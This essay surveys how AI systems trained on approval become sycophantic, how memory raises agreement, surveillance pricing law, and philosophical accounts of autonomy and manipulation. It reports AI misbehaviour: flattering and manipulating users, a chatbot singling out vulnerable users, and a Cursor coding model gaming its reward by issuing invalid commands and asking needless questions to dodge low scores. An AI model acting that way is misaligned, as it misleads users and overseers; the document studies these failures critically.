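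OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. That trial was unlikely to reveal the model's sycophancy, because it relied largely on the same kind of approval that had helped to cause it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update. It changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

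OpenAI released several changes at once, so it is impossible to tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI describes a model that became too agreeable in general, and neither statement mentions the model treating vulnerable users differently.

Ratings of Anthropic's assistant, Claude, suggest that real feedback does give models an incentive to mislead. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran an automated classifier on more than 500,000 user-rated interactions. The classifier flagged conversations that could distort users' beliefs, lead them to leave moral judgments to the AI, or lead them to let it make personal decisions for them. Users gave all three kinds a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

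Ratings were also above average when the transcript suggested that the user had adopted a false belief. They were well below average when the user had acted on the AI's judgment or words in ways that did not reflect their own values, often because the user expressed regret. People can penalise an assistant for harm they notice, but someone who doesn't realise that a belief is false has no reason to complain. Severe cases are rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe problem was a serious risk of distorted beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

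Companies usually train AI systems on a model of people's preferences instead of raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. When the model chose the best of up to 32 replies, the share of disempowering ones changed little. A more careful reward signal seems to remove most of the incentive that raw ratings create for such replies, but not to discourage them.

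Meta has trained more directly for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the company's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used them to select replies for further training. The main reward came from paid annotators, because users' behaviour was too noisy. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long trials, by up to 19.4% on one measure.

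Such training can go wrong even for the company, as it did with Version 12. A reward model trained on user conversations scored that version higher in over 70% of comparisons, but real engagement fell, and the chatbot had started to use far too many emojis. Meta noticed because it measured engagement directly. Nie and colleagues report no comparable measure of whether users were better off, so their results cannot show whether the added engagement harmed anyone.

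A coding model deployed by the software company Cursor learned to avoid bad feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that Cursor trains the model on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. At first the company discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command. The model learned to avoid low scores by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it began asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits. Engineers found both problems and changed the reward. This resembles the booking assistant's evasions, but the model exploited a flaw in the scoring and did not single out particular users.

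### Memory as a second route

Memory can make an assistant more agreeable without further training, because a stored profile changes what the model reads before it answers. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* with 38 US college students, who used a chatbot for everyday questions for two weeks and sent an average of 90 messages. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice on conflicts, with and without each student's context. Another model judged whether the advice acknowledged that the person asking had done anything wrong.

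A profile summarising the student raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout, but receiving the full conversations raised its agreement by 25%. Neither the profile nor the full conversations significantly changed GPT-5.1's agreement. Part of the effect may not depend on the individual, since artificial conversations unrelated to the student also raised agreement, by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

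Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini, to explain political topics, and had the students rate how closely each explanation reflected their views. Context increased this mirroring only when the model could infer the student's politics accurately, which GPT-4.1 Mini did for 71% of students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. Agreement can rise with any long conversation, but to slant an explanation toward someone's opinions, a model has to predict them correctly.

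The way an assistant stores memories also matters. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) compared three commercial memory systems with keeping the earlier chat. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality, then asked the model a multiple-choice question on the same subject. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's wrong answer. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2.

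| What the model received | Switched on moral questions | Switched on science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Full earlier chat | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Memories from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Memories from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

All five models tested became more sycophantic with memory systems. On the moral questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's sycophancy rate rose from 1.6% with the full chat to 40.2% with Mem0. This is consistent with the finding that a profile left GPT-5.1 unchanged, because Jain and colleagues used general profiles of real students, whereas Bensal and colleagues stored a mistake that bore directly on the question.

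The main cause appears to be that the memory systems extract short statements from the chat, mostly from the user's side, and tend to lose the assistant's corrections. With Mem0, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's moral mistake (43.7%) or criticised it (42.1%). It fell to 6.9% if the user explicitly accepted the criticism, because the retraction also entered the memory. The way a system presents memories also contributes. The models switched more often when the researchers labelled the full chat as memories than when they provided the same text with minimal instructions.

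In a repeat of the test, a warning that memories might contain opinions or misconceptions reduced Mem0's rate from 41.0% to 26.5%, but slightly worsened recall of facts on a separate benchmark. Including the assistant's side of the conversation reduced the rate to 20.3%. Replacing the extracted statements with a summary of both sides lowered the rate most, to 12.8%, and slightly improved recall. That was still about double the rate with the full chat. Bensal and colleagues caution that their summaries might work less well over months of use because they have no way to reconcile new information with old.

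Stored beliefs could also correct a model. When the user had been right and the model wrong, memories led the model to change to the right answer on 72% to 87% of the moral questions, depending on the system. The models relied on what the user believed, whether or not it was true. These experiments didn't reward models for agreeing, so they show increased agreement but don't provide evidence of exploitation.

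Memory and approval could still reinforce each other. In the therapy simulation, the model picked out its victims using traits listed in a section of the prompt labelled as memory. A company that trains on thumbs-up ratings from conversations with stored profiles rewards the model for winning approval and gives it information it could use to identify susceptible users. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. Detecting targeting would require comparing how the same model treats different kinds of users, and the published accounts from OpenAI, Meta and Cursor don't include that comparison.

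## Prices set from predictions about the buyer

A seller can exploit a prediction about a customer without flattering, persuading or deceiving anyone. The seller only has to estimate the customer's willingness to pay, which is the highest price at which they would still buy. If a shopper would pay up to $10 for something that normally costs $6, a seller who knows this can charge $10. The shopper buys the product either way and thinks no differently of it, but pays $4 more. This may wrong the shopper even though nobody manipulated them.

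Economists call charging people different prices for the same thing price discrimination. Suppose three buyers value a product at $10, $6 and $4, and it costs nothing to make. If everyone pays the same price, the seller can charge $6, sell two units and earn $12. The first buyer gains $4, the second pays what the product is worth to them, and the third goes without. (A price of $4 would also earn $12, but even a tiny production cost would make $6 more profitable.) A seller who knows all three valuations can charge $10, $6 and $4 and earn $20. All three buyers then get the product, but none of them gains from the purchase because each pays the full amount they value it at.

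Economists who defend personal prices and those who object to them can both point to this example. The third buyer gets a product that was too expensive before, and the combined gain of seller and buyers rises from $16 to $20. But the seller takes all of it. The outcome changes again if the seller can identify only one of the buyers and charges whatever earns the most:

| Whom the seller can identify | Prices charged | Seller earns | Buyers gain | Who buys |
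|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $6 for everyone | $12 | $4 | First and second |
| Only the third buyer | $6, $6, $4 | $16 | $4 | All three |
| Only the first buyer | $10, $4, $4 | $18 | $2 | All three |
| Only the second buyer | $10, $6, $10 | $16 | $0 | First and second |
| Everybody | $10, $6, $4 | $20 | $0 | All three |

A student discount resembles the second row, where the seller earns more and no buyer is worse off. The fourth row is the worst for buyers, because the third buyer still goes without the product and the others lose their whole gain.

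Dirk Bergemann, Benjamin Brooks and Stephen Morris worked out the full range of outcomes for a monopolist in *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (2015). The seller always earns at least as much as it would from a single price, and buyers never pay more than the product is worth to them. Within those limits, any division of the available gains is possible, depending on what the seller knows. In this example, the buyers could end up with anything from nothing to $8. Whether personal prices help buyers therefore depends on which data the seller has.

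Real sellers also have competitors and sometimes misjudge buyers. If the seller mistakes the second buyer for the first and asks for $10, it loses a $6 sale. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, reviews the limited research in its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026). According to the review, personalized prices probably raise profits, help some consumers and hurt others, and are less likely to benefit consumers as the pricing becomes more sophisticated. One study it cites, by Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou, found that consumers can be worse off when only some companies can personalize prices than when all or none can.

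The FTC also lists hypothetical cases that would worry it. A delivery company charges more to people who seem unable to leave home, a hotel charges more to someone travelling to a funeral, and a ride-hailing company charges more to users who have no competitor's app on their phone. In each case, the seller predicts how few alternatives the customer has, not how much they like the product. One fact about someone's circumstances can be enough to predict this, and AI systems tend to predict circumstances better than opinions.

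### Evidence of individual prices

In July 2024, the FTC began its first study of pricing based on personal data, commonly called surveillance pricing. It questioned firms that supply retailers with pricing tools. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), FTC staff found that these tools can set individual prices using demographics, browsing and purchase history, mouse movements, and products left in an online cart. The firms' clients included grocery stores. Fortune (2024) reported that Revionics, one of the firms questioned, denied that its software recommends prices for specific individuals.

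These findings describe what the tools can do but not how many shoppers have paid a price set this way. Two years after the study began, the FTC still described the extent of the practice as "not well understood".

Other investigators have compared the prices that different people see. Anoni.net's *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026) describes two cases that the city council cited. In the first, prices differed by up to 23% between individuals during pricing experiments on a major grocery delivery platform. But such experiments can assign prices at random, so the gap does not show that the platform had predicted what anyone would pay. In the second, a television's price rose from $499.99 to $599.99 after the customer pulled into the store's car park. This suggests that the seller used the customer's location, but anyone parked there may have seen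 the higher price.

*NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) describes another case of pricing by location. A reporter changed a browser's location and found that booking sites charged people in San Francisco more than people in Phoenix or the Midwest for the same New York hotel rooms. These prices apply to groups and require no model of the individual.

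The largest price differences come from ride-hailing. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, had volunteers check Uber and Lyft prices on 30 routes in 17 states in March and April. They generally checked the same ride within six minutes of each other. The median gap between a route's highest and lowest price was 42.4%, and on several routes the highest was more than double the lowest. Both companies deny personalising base fares or using surveillance pricing, and Uber objected that its prices change nearly every second. The tests do not show whether personal data caused the differences.

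A company that varied only its discounts could truthfully say that its base fares were not personal. Nearly half of the prices that the volunteers saw included an advertised discount or saving, and in 12.4% of those cases the reduced price was still higher than the median price without a discount. Consumer Reports also cites an analysis of US rides in which the share of Lyft rides with an explicit discount rose from 1.9% in 2023 to 21.25% in 2025.

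The most direct allegation of individual pricing comes from a whistleblower at a major ride-hailing company who, according to Smalley, described an app that charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way home. The evidence about airlines mostly concerns what they intend to do. A letter from the Office of Senator Warner (2025) quotes the pricing firm Fetcherr as suggesting that its algorithms would consider a customer's past purchases and "customer lifetime value". Delta told the Associated Press that it has never used, tested or planned individual offers based on personal data, as Durbin (2026) reports in *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data*. JetBlue and Walmart also deny using personal information to set prices, while Target says it does not use such information to raise prices.

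The House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) cited a study in which AI pricing based on consumer information raised an airline's revenue by up to 6%, and wrote that this increase comes at consumers' expense. That may be true, but higher revenue alone does not prove it, because an airline also earns more when lower prices attract people who would not otherwise have flown.

Better evidence may come from the orders the FTC sent to nine companies on 28 October 2026: Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart and Target. They must document the data, tools and procedures they use to set prices. The ride-hailing and delivery companies must do the same for workers' pay, where the useful prediction is the lowest offer a driver will accept. According to *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026), each company has 45 days to respond, so the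 first answers are due in mid-December. For now, there is good evidence that sellers have the tools and that people see different prices, but very little public evidence that any large seller sets prices from a model of each customer.

### Maryland's ban on higher prices

Lawmakers have acted without waiting for that evidence. Maryland's Protection From Predatory Pricing Act, in force since 1 October 2026, prohibits food shops of at least 15,000 square feet and grocery delivery services from using personal data to set a higher price for an individual or a group. The ban covers only food exempt from sales tax, so it excludes most ready-to-eat meals. Personal data means any information that someone could reasonably link to an identifiable consumer, except public and de-identified information. A separate rule prohibits these businesses from using data about protected characteristics, such as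 race, to deny people advantages that others receive.

The Maryland Department of Legislative Services lists nine exceptions to the act. They include promotional offers, loyalty schemes that anyone can join, subscriptions, and differences in cost or local demand. Another allows any price a customer receives in exchange for agreeing to provide personal data. Fines can reach $10,000 for a violation and $25,000 for each repeat violation. But the attorney general must first give the business 45 days to correct the problem, and shoppers cannot sue under the act.

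The Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* prohibits "a higher price" without defining the normal price, which leaves a gap in the ban. In the example with three buyers, a grocer could set the shelf price at $10 and send the second buyer a $4 coupon and the third a $6 coupon. Each buyer would then pay exactly what the product is worth to them, and the exception for promotions would probably cover the coupons.

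### Disclosure in New York

New York State lets sellers use a consumer's personal data to set prices, but its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires any price that an algorithm sets this way to carry the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." The act also forbids discriminatory uses of data about protected characteristics.

The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued before the state could enforce the law. It argued that the label violates the US First Amendment's guarantee of free speech by forcing retailers to express a misleading opinion written by the government. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case on 8 October 2025. As the legal news site Mondaq reports, he held that the label is factual, uncontroversial and reasonably related to the state's interest in transparency. The dismissal also ended a pause on enforcement, according to Loeb & Loeb's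 *Now Enforceable in New York* (2025). The retailers appealed, and both sides filed their main briefs in early 2026.

The label is accurate, but a shopper cannot tell from it whether the price is higher or lower than other people's, or which data affected it. The FTC says in its August 2026 draft that where people reasonably expect a uniform price, the seller should disclose that the price is personal, how it was personalized and what types of data were involved. Calling the price "specially selected" would not be enough, but a seller could probably comply by stating that it had estimated the customer's willingness to pay from earlier purchases on the same account.

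The FTC bases its draft on its existing power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. A customer who does not know that a price is personal has no reason to open a private browser window, try another shop or correct a mistake in the data. Congress has not given the agency power to ban personal prices outright, and the draft takes no position on whether they can be unfair even when sellers disclose them. The draft is not binding, and the agency had not published a final version by mid-November.

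### Broader bans

New York City's council went further on 12 November 2026, when it voted 44 to 5 for a bill that covers nearly all goods and services. According to Anoni.net, the bill would bar businesses from using an algorithm and personal data to offer customers different prices for the same thing, even if they disclosed it. Personal data includes anything that a business could reasonably link to a particular person or device. Businesses could still calculate trip and delivery fees or measure local demand using location data that customers provide. Insurance, credit pricing based on credit reports, and prices that other laws require or authorize would also be exempt.

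The city's rules for discounts are stricter than Maryland's. A loyalty scheme may reward past purchases, but the business may not combine that history with other personal data. Discounts for veterans, older people or teachers are legal only if the customer volunteers that status; shops may not infer it. In the example, the third buyer could still claim a student discount, but the seller could not legally use browsing data to work out who would pay $10. A loyalty scheme could still reveal some of what buyers would pay, because purchase history is a good basis for predictions.

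Fines can reach $1,000 per violation. Small local businesses can avoid a penalty for a first violation by correcting it and giving full refunds within 30 days. The bill was awaiting the mayor's signature on 14 November and would take effect a year after becoming law.

Other places have also chosen bans. In June 2026, Connecticut became the second state, after Maryland, to bar retailers from using personally identifiable data to customize prices (Silverstein, *Connecticut becomes second state to regulate dynamic pricing*, 2026). New Jersey followed in July with a law on grocery prices that covers data from websites and from cameras, sensors and biometric monitoring in shops (MediaPost, *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries*, 2026). The state also banned new electronic shelf labels for a year, although these labels normally show everyone the same price. Seattle's mayor signed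 a ban in October. New York State's legislature passed one in June, but Smalley reports that the governor had not signed it by mid-November.

*Maryland Becomes the First State to Restrict Surveillance Pricing* (Bershteyn, Lent and colleagues, 2026) describes three bills pending in Congress. One covers grocery stores and their electronic labels. The One Fair Price Act would ban using surveillance data to charge different prices for almost any product. The Stop AI Price Gouging and Wage Fixing Act would restrict automated systems that use personal information, behaviour or biometrics to customize prices.

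### The sellers' case

Retailers argue that most personal prices are discounts, and that a badly written law would take these discounts away from the people who need them. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, made a similar argument to the FTC, according to anoni.net. It pointed to loyalty schemes, personal coupons and student discounts, and asked the agency to compare personal prices with a retailer's real internal baseline. It also warned that a screen has little room for a detailed disclosure. The law firm DLA Piper says in *Maryland's dynamic pricing crackdown* (2026) that the state's ban could raise shelf prices.

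The worry about access is reasonable, since a single price of $6 leaves the third buyer without the product. But a perfectly fitted price would not make that buyer better off, because they would pay $4 for something worth $4 to them. People on low incomes benefit from personal prices only when competition, an error or a rule leaves them some of the gain. Most of the new laws keep ordinary discounts legal, which weakens the claim that bans would abolish them.

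Consumer Reports adds that personal prices make it harder to shop around. A friend's recommendation or an online list of the best deals is of little use if everyone sees a different price. The organization accepts that some people may pay less, but asks the FTC to act if consumers in general are worse off.

Enforcement will be difficult under any of these laws, because each customer sees only one price. New York City's bill would let shoppers ask which personal data a business considered and how it used that data, but they would first need a reason to ask. In Maryland, the attorney general's office said it needed another lawyer and a technologist, at about $325,000 a year. The legislature's analysts assumed that, until the number of complaints is known, extra costs would be minimal and mainly for training and technical expertise.

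## What autonomy means when choices can be predicted

Many people dislike the idea of a company predicting what they will do, even if it does them no harm. A natural explanation is that prediction threatens their autonomy, meaning their ability to govern their own lives and to act for reasons they accept as their own. Philosophers disagree about what autonomy requires, so they also disagree about when a predictive model threatens it.

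### Whether predictable people are less autonomous

A building inspector's friend can predict that the inspector will refuse a bribe because he knows she thinks bribery is wrong and acts on her beliefs. His accuracy is therefore a sign of her autonomy. She would be no more autonomous if her friends had to guess what she would do. Someone who decided whether to take bribes by tossing a coin would be harder to predict and less autonomous.

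This argument shows that predictability alone does not reduce autonomy. A system's ability to steer a person depends on how the person's response changes with the system's action. The inspector refuses a bribe whatever the sum and however politely a developer offers it. In the earlier notation, P(*y* | *x*, *a*) is the same for every *a*, so a developer with a perfect model of her would gain nothing from it. Her colleague refuses on most days but gives in when he is tired and the developer presents the money as a favour between friends. He is harder to predict than she is, but much easier to exploit for anyone who can tell when he is tired.

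A predictive model threatens a person's autonomy mainly when it captures how their choices are affected by things they would not accept as reasons. People who choose for good reasons can still be exploited. A traveller on the way to a funeral has an excellent reason to pay whatever the hotel asks, and a hotel that predicts this can raise the price without interfering with how the traveller decides.

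### When the person hears the forecast

The inspector will still refuse if her friend tells her his forecast, but other forecasts fail once the person hears them. In 1960, the British scientist Donald MacKay argued that this would limit even a perfect brain scanner. Suppose a scientist predicts someone's choice from the state of their brain. If the person comes to believe the forecast, their brain changes, and the forecast no longer rests on accurate data. The scientist may be right as long as nobody tells the person, but the person has no reason to treat the choice as settled.

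The clearest case is a person who always does the opposite of what she hears. Let *p* be the forecast, 1 for "she will" and 0 for "she won't", and let *y* be what she does. Then

*y* = 1 − *p*

Suppose a person hears a forecast *p* of her choice, where 1 means yes and 0 means no, and always does the opposite, so her choice is *y* = 1 − *p*. The forecast is correct only if *p* = 1 − *p*, which means *p* = ½. But the forecaster has to answer yes or no, so every forecast she hears is wrong, however much data the forecaster has. This does not prove that she has free will, because a program that prints 1 when it receives 0, and 0 when it receives 1, would also make every forecast wrong. Nor does it make her hard to control, since anyone who wants her to do something only has to tell her that she won't.

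*An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) extended the result to forecasts that nobody announces. An insurer that turns down a driver because of a bad record reveals its belief that the driver will have another accident. The driver may then take more care and prove the insurer wrong. An advertisement or a price can also reveal a forecast.

Scriven's proof concerns a person who wants to falsify a forecast of her choice, knows everything the predictor knows, and has time to work out what follows from it before choosing. If this information implied that she would choose option A, she would see this and choose something else, so it must imply either a false forecast or no forecast. Staying silent does not help the predictor. Scriven writes, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." The proof also requires that she care more about surprising the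 predictor than about any difference between the options. If one holiday is worth $1,000 to her and another $900, proving the predictor wrong has to be worth more than $100.

Users of AI assistants almost never meet these conditions, because they do not know what data the company holds and cannot rerun its model. They could still choose at random, which Scriven recommends to people who cannot work out the forecast. With *n* options, this cuts the predictor's chance of success to 1/*n*, but the person avoids prediction only by leaving the choice to a random process.

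### Forecasts that come true after people hear them

Most people do not simply reverse what they hear, and a forecast can be a probability instead of a yes or no. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, in a separate paper, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a correct public forecast then exists under a mild condition. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a short version of the argument. Let *p* be a forecast between 0 and 1, and let *R*(*p*) be the result once people have heard it, also between 0 and 1. Assume that *R* is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the result jump. Now take the difference between result and forecast:

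*h*(*p*) = *R*(*p*) − *p*

The difference *R*(*p*) − *p* is at least 0 when *p* = 0 and at most 0 when *p* = 1, because the result *R*(*p*) always lies between 0 and 1. Since the difference is continuous, it must equal zero for some *p* in that range. At that point *R*(*p*) = *p*, and the forecast comes true.

Suppose 70% of an exercise app's users will go running tomorrow if the app makes no forecast. Higher forecasts make them more complacent, and the share who run after hearing forecast *p* is 0.8 − 0.6*p*. If the app announces 70%, only 38% run. If it announces 50%, 50% run and the forecast is correct. The theorem doesn't apply to a person who always does the opposite of what is forecast, because her behaviour jumps from one extreme to the other.

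Finding such a forecast is harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know *R*, including how far people will believe the announcement. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of market exchange, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

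Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, avoids part of this difficulty by making forecasts random. His method learns from people's responses to earlier forecasts and works even if a small change in the forecast abruptly changes their behaviour. For example, a user might run whenever the app puts the chance below 50% and stay at home otherwise. If the app picks 49% or 51% at random each day, she runs on about half of the days, so the forecasts are right on average. Taken at face value, they are also useless, because they don't show which days she will run. Perdomo proves that forecasts can satisfy very demanding tests of this kind of accuracy and still explain none of the variation in what people do.

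For some groups, several different forecasts can be self-confirming. If users like to do what others do, a forecast that 10% will run may lead 10% to run, and a forecast of 90% may lead 90% to run. Either forecast would then come true, and the app's owner chooses which to publish. This is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish between a platform that predicts well by learning what people are like and one that does so by steering them towards behaviour that suits its forecasts. An accurate public forecast may therefore have changed what people did.

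Some of the power that comes from predicting people depends on keeping the prediction secret. The program that steered players between two squares predicted where each player was likely to go next. A player who heard this prediction and knew the program's goal could have gone the other way. A shopper who learns that a shop expects her to pay $10 can look for a cheaper one. But a tourist who hears that he will probably like a cool, photogenic garden has no reason to change his mind. Noticing that a message is tailored to them protects people much less. In the investment experiment, people noticed the tailoring, but it still influenced them.

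### Accounts of autonomy

Suppose Nadia is saving for a deposit on a flat. Her assistant has learned from months of conversation that she would refuse a holiday on credit midweek, but would probably accept one late on Sunday, when she dreads going back to work. It offers her one on Sunday night, and she accepts.

Under Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account, whether Nadia acted autonomously depends on whether she endorses the desire she acted on. Frankfurt compares two drug addicts with the same craving, one who wishes it did not move him and one who is content with it. Only the reluctant addict acts against his own will. If Nadia regards her Sunday mood as a weakness and wants to resist it, the offer helped a desire she rejects override one she endorses. If she is glad that something made her take a holiday, she acted autonomously, even though the assistant did the same thing. The company's records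 show the same booking in both cases, so a system that learns only from bookings cannot distinguish them.

Frankfurt's account has trouble with a system that changes which desires a person endorses. If an assistant spent a year praising spontaneity and belittling savers, Nadia might come to approve of her Sunday impulses, and she would then pass his test. Frankfurt accepted this consequence because he thought it irrelevant how people come to identify with their desires.

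John Christman and Alfred Mele think the desire's history does matter. Christman asks whether Nadia would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on how it had developed and nothing distorted her reflection. As Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) explain in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, he combines this authenticity condition with a competence condition, which requires that she be able to think through her options, form intentions and act on them. They add that she need not reflect on every choice, as long as she could.

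Mele gives the example of a dean who wants a philosopher to work as hard as her most dedicated colleague, and has brainwashers implant the colleague's values in her overnight. The two philosophers now care about the same things, but only the colleague does so autonomously, because the brainwashers bypassed the first philosopher's ability to assess and shape her own values.

Christman and Mele can both object to the year of praise for spontaneity if it bypassed Nadia's judgment. The chat log would help show whether it did, because the log records how the influence developed. People can seldom trace how they picked up values from their parents or friends. The single Sunday offer is a harder case for these accounts, because the assistant only chose the moment when Nadia's wish for a holiday was strongest and did not create the wish.

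Philip Pettit's theory of freedom concerns power rather than state of mind. It holds that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in her choices at will, without any effective check. A slave is unfree even if the master never gives an unwelcome order, because the slave depends on the master's goodwill. On this view, the company could wrong Nadia by holding the model, even if it never made the Sunday offer. Susser and colleagues describe a real case. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenage users felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at teenagers, but did not deny that it could.

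Pettit's theory needs limits, because without them every close friendship would count as domination. Old friends can also predict and hurt each other, but they usually have similar power over one another, and either can leave. The model's accuracy matters too, because forecasts of Nadia that are little better than guesses give the company little power over her in particular. Instead of deleting the model, the company could give Nadia, or a court or regulator acting for her, real control over how it uses the forecasts.

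### Definitions of manipulation

The Sunday offer may count as manipulation even if it leaves Nadia's autonomy largely intact. Susser and colleagues, drawing on a survey by the philosopher Robert Noggle, list three common ideas of manipulation: influence that bypasses reason, pressure that falls short of coercion, and trickery. Under their own definition, which is closest to trickery, manipulators intentionally and covertly influence people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in those people's decision-making. The influence is covert if people are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to understand what affected them.

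This definition fits the Sunday offer well, because Nadia sees the offer but doesn't know why it arrived on Sunday. Susser and colleagues give a similar example of a psychiatrist's advertisements that appear only to people a system has flagged as possibly depressed, at the times of day when it predicts they feel worst. The same advertisement would probably not be manipulative if it were shown to people looking for a doctor on a health website.

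Influence can be manipulative even when its purpose is good. A cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, because the arrangement affects their choices without their noticing, whereas a nutrition label gives them information to consider. Susser and colleagues hold that even helpful manipulation harms people by hiding from them why they acted, though a large enough benefit may justify it.

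Other philosophers object that people also manipulate each other openly. A father who sighs that nobody ever visits him is hiding nothing. His daughter may see exactly what he is doing and still feel too guilty to stay away. Susser and colleagues reply that manipulators like him are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing, and that someone who notices an influence can take it into account. This reply underestimates open pressure, because people can know why they feel guilty and still be unable to stop feeling that way.

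On Noggle's account, manipulation does not have to be secret. He holds that beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards. Beliefs should fit the evidence, for example, and emotions should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of those standards as the manipulator understands them. A father who tries to make his daughter feel guilty for neglecting him is manipulating her if he thinks she has nothing to feel guilty about, but not if he sincerely believes she has neglected him, even if he is wrong.

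This is difficult to apply to an AI system, because it is unclear whether the system has any view of what Nadia ought to feel. Michael Klenk avoids the problem by defining manipulation through indifference. His manipulator wants a particular response and does not care whether the method helps the other person see good reasons for it. His definition fits systems that learn only from results. A system rewarded only for bookings will give relevant reasons until something else sells better. The definition also fits the simulated therapy chatbots, which were rewarded in training only for approval.

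The three definitions give different answers about what an assistant might do to get Nadia to book:

| What the assistant does | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Faulty standards (Noggle) | Indifference (Klenk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times the offer for Sunday night without telling her | Manipulation | Manipulation, if her mood distorts her judgment | Manipulation |
| Openly keeps telling her that she is letting her friends down | Not manipulation | Manipulation, if she has no reason to feel guilty | Manipulation |
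| Gives her a true and relevant reason, but only because it raises bookings | Usually not | Not manipulation | Manipulation |

Nobody could tell from a true message alone that the system would have sent a misleading one just as readily. Klenk's definition draws attention to this risk, though it may seem too strict to call a true and relevant reason manipulative, and most advertising would probably count as manipulative too.

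### Predicting what an unconscious patient would choose

A prediction may serve people's autonomy when they cannot exercise it themselves. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state six months after a cardiac arrest. She depends on artificial nutrition and left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the treatment to continue. Under the standard of substituted judgment, they should try to choose what she would have chosen. As *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) points out, often no option is medically better in such cases, so the decision depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits.

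Relatives who have to choose a patient's treatment find the decision distressing and often get it wrong. According to studies that Earp and colleagues cite, relatives identify the patient's choice only slightly more often than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical model that would predict a patient's wishes from a survey of people with similar characteristics, such as age, gender and religion. Critics objected that such a model ignores the patient's own reasons.

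Earp and colleagues respond with a personalized version, the P4. Developers would fine-tune a language model on the patient's emails, posts and medical records, or on answers the patient gave to questions about treatment while still able to. Developers could give medical records more weight than data such as shopping history. The model would forecast which treatment the patient would want, how strongly, and how much say the patient would want the family to have. At least at first, relatives with legal authority would decide how to use the forecast.

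Some critics argue that software cannot respect patients' autonomy because it cannot appreciate the reasons behind their preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody requires relatives to appreciate those reasons. If a son remembers his mother saying she would never want a feeding tube, doctors would take his word for it even if he did not know why she felt that way. The reply is fair, but the mother was talking about the treatment in question. A model that infers the same preference from her emails relies on evidence much less directly connected to the decision.

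Patients may also care how others work out their wishes. Someone might accept a forecast based on a questionnaire but not one based on old social-media posts. Earp and colleagues would let people refuse the P4 or exclude particular data. For patients who never gave their view, they leave open whether doctors should build a model with a relative's consent, use only public information, build one without consent, or not use a model. They cite evidence that only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that relatives often do not know their preferences.

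*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) argues that if a patient left relevant evidence, relatives and doctors could use it directly, and if not, the model has nothing useful to learn from. This objection is weaker if many patients fall between the two extremes, with clues scattered across thousands of messages. Such clues may be common for general attitudes. Park and colleagues' interviews, for example, often let a model infer answers that participants had not stated. But decisions about life support are less familiar than most survey questions, and digital twins have predicted people's reactions to unfamiliar material poorly.

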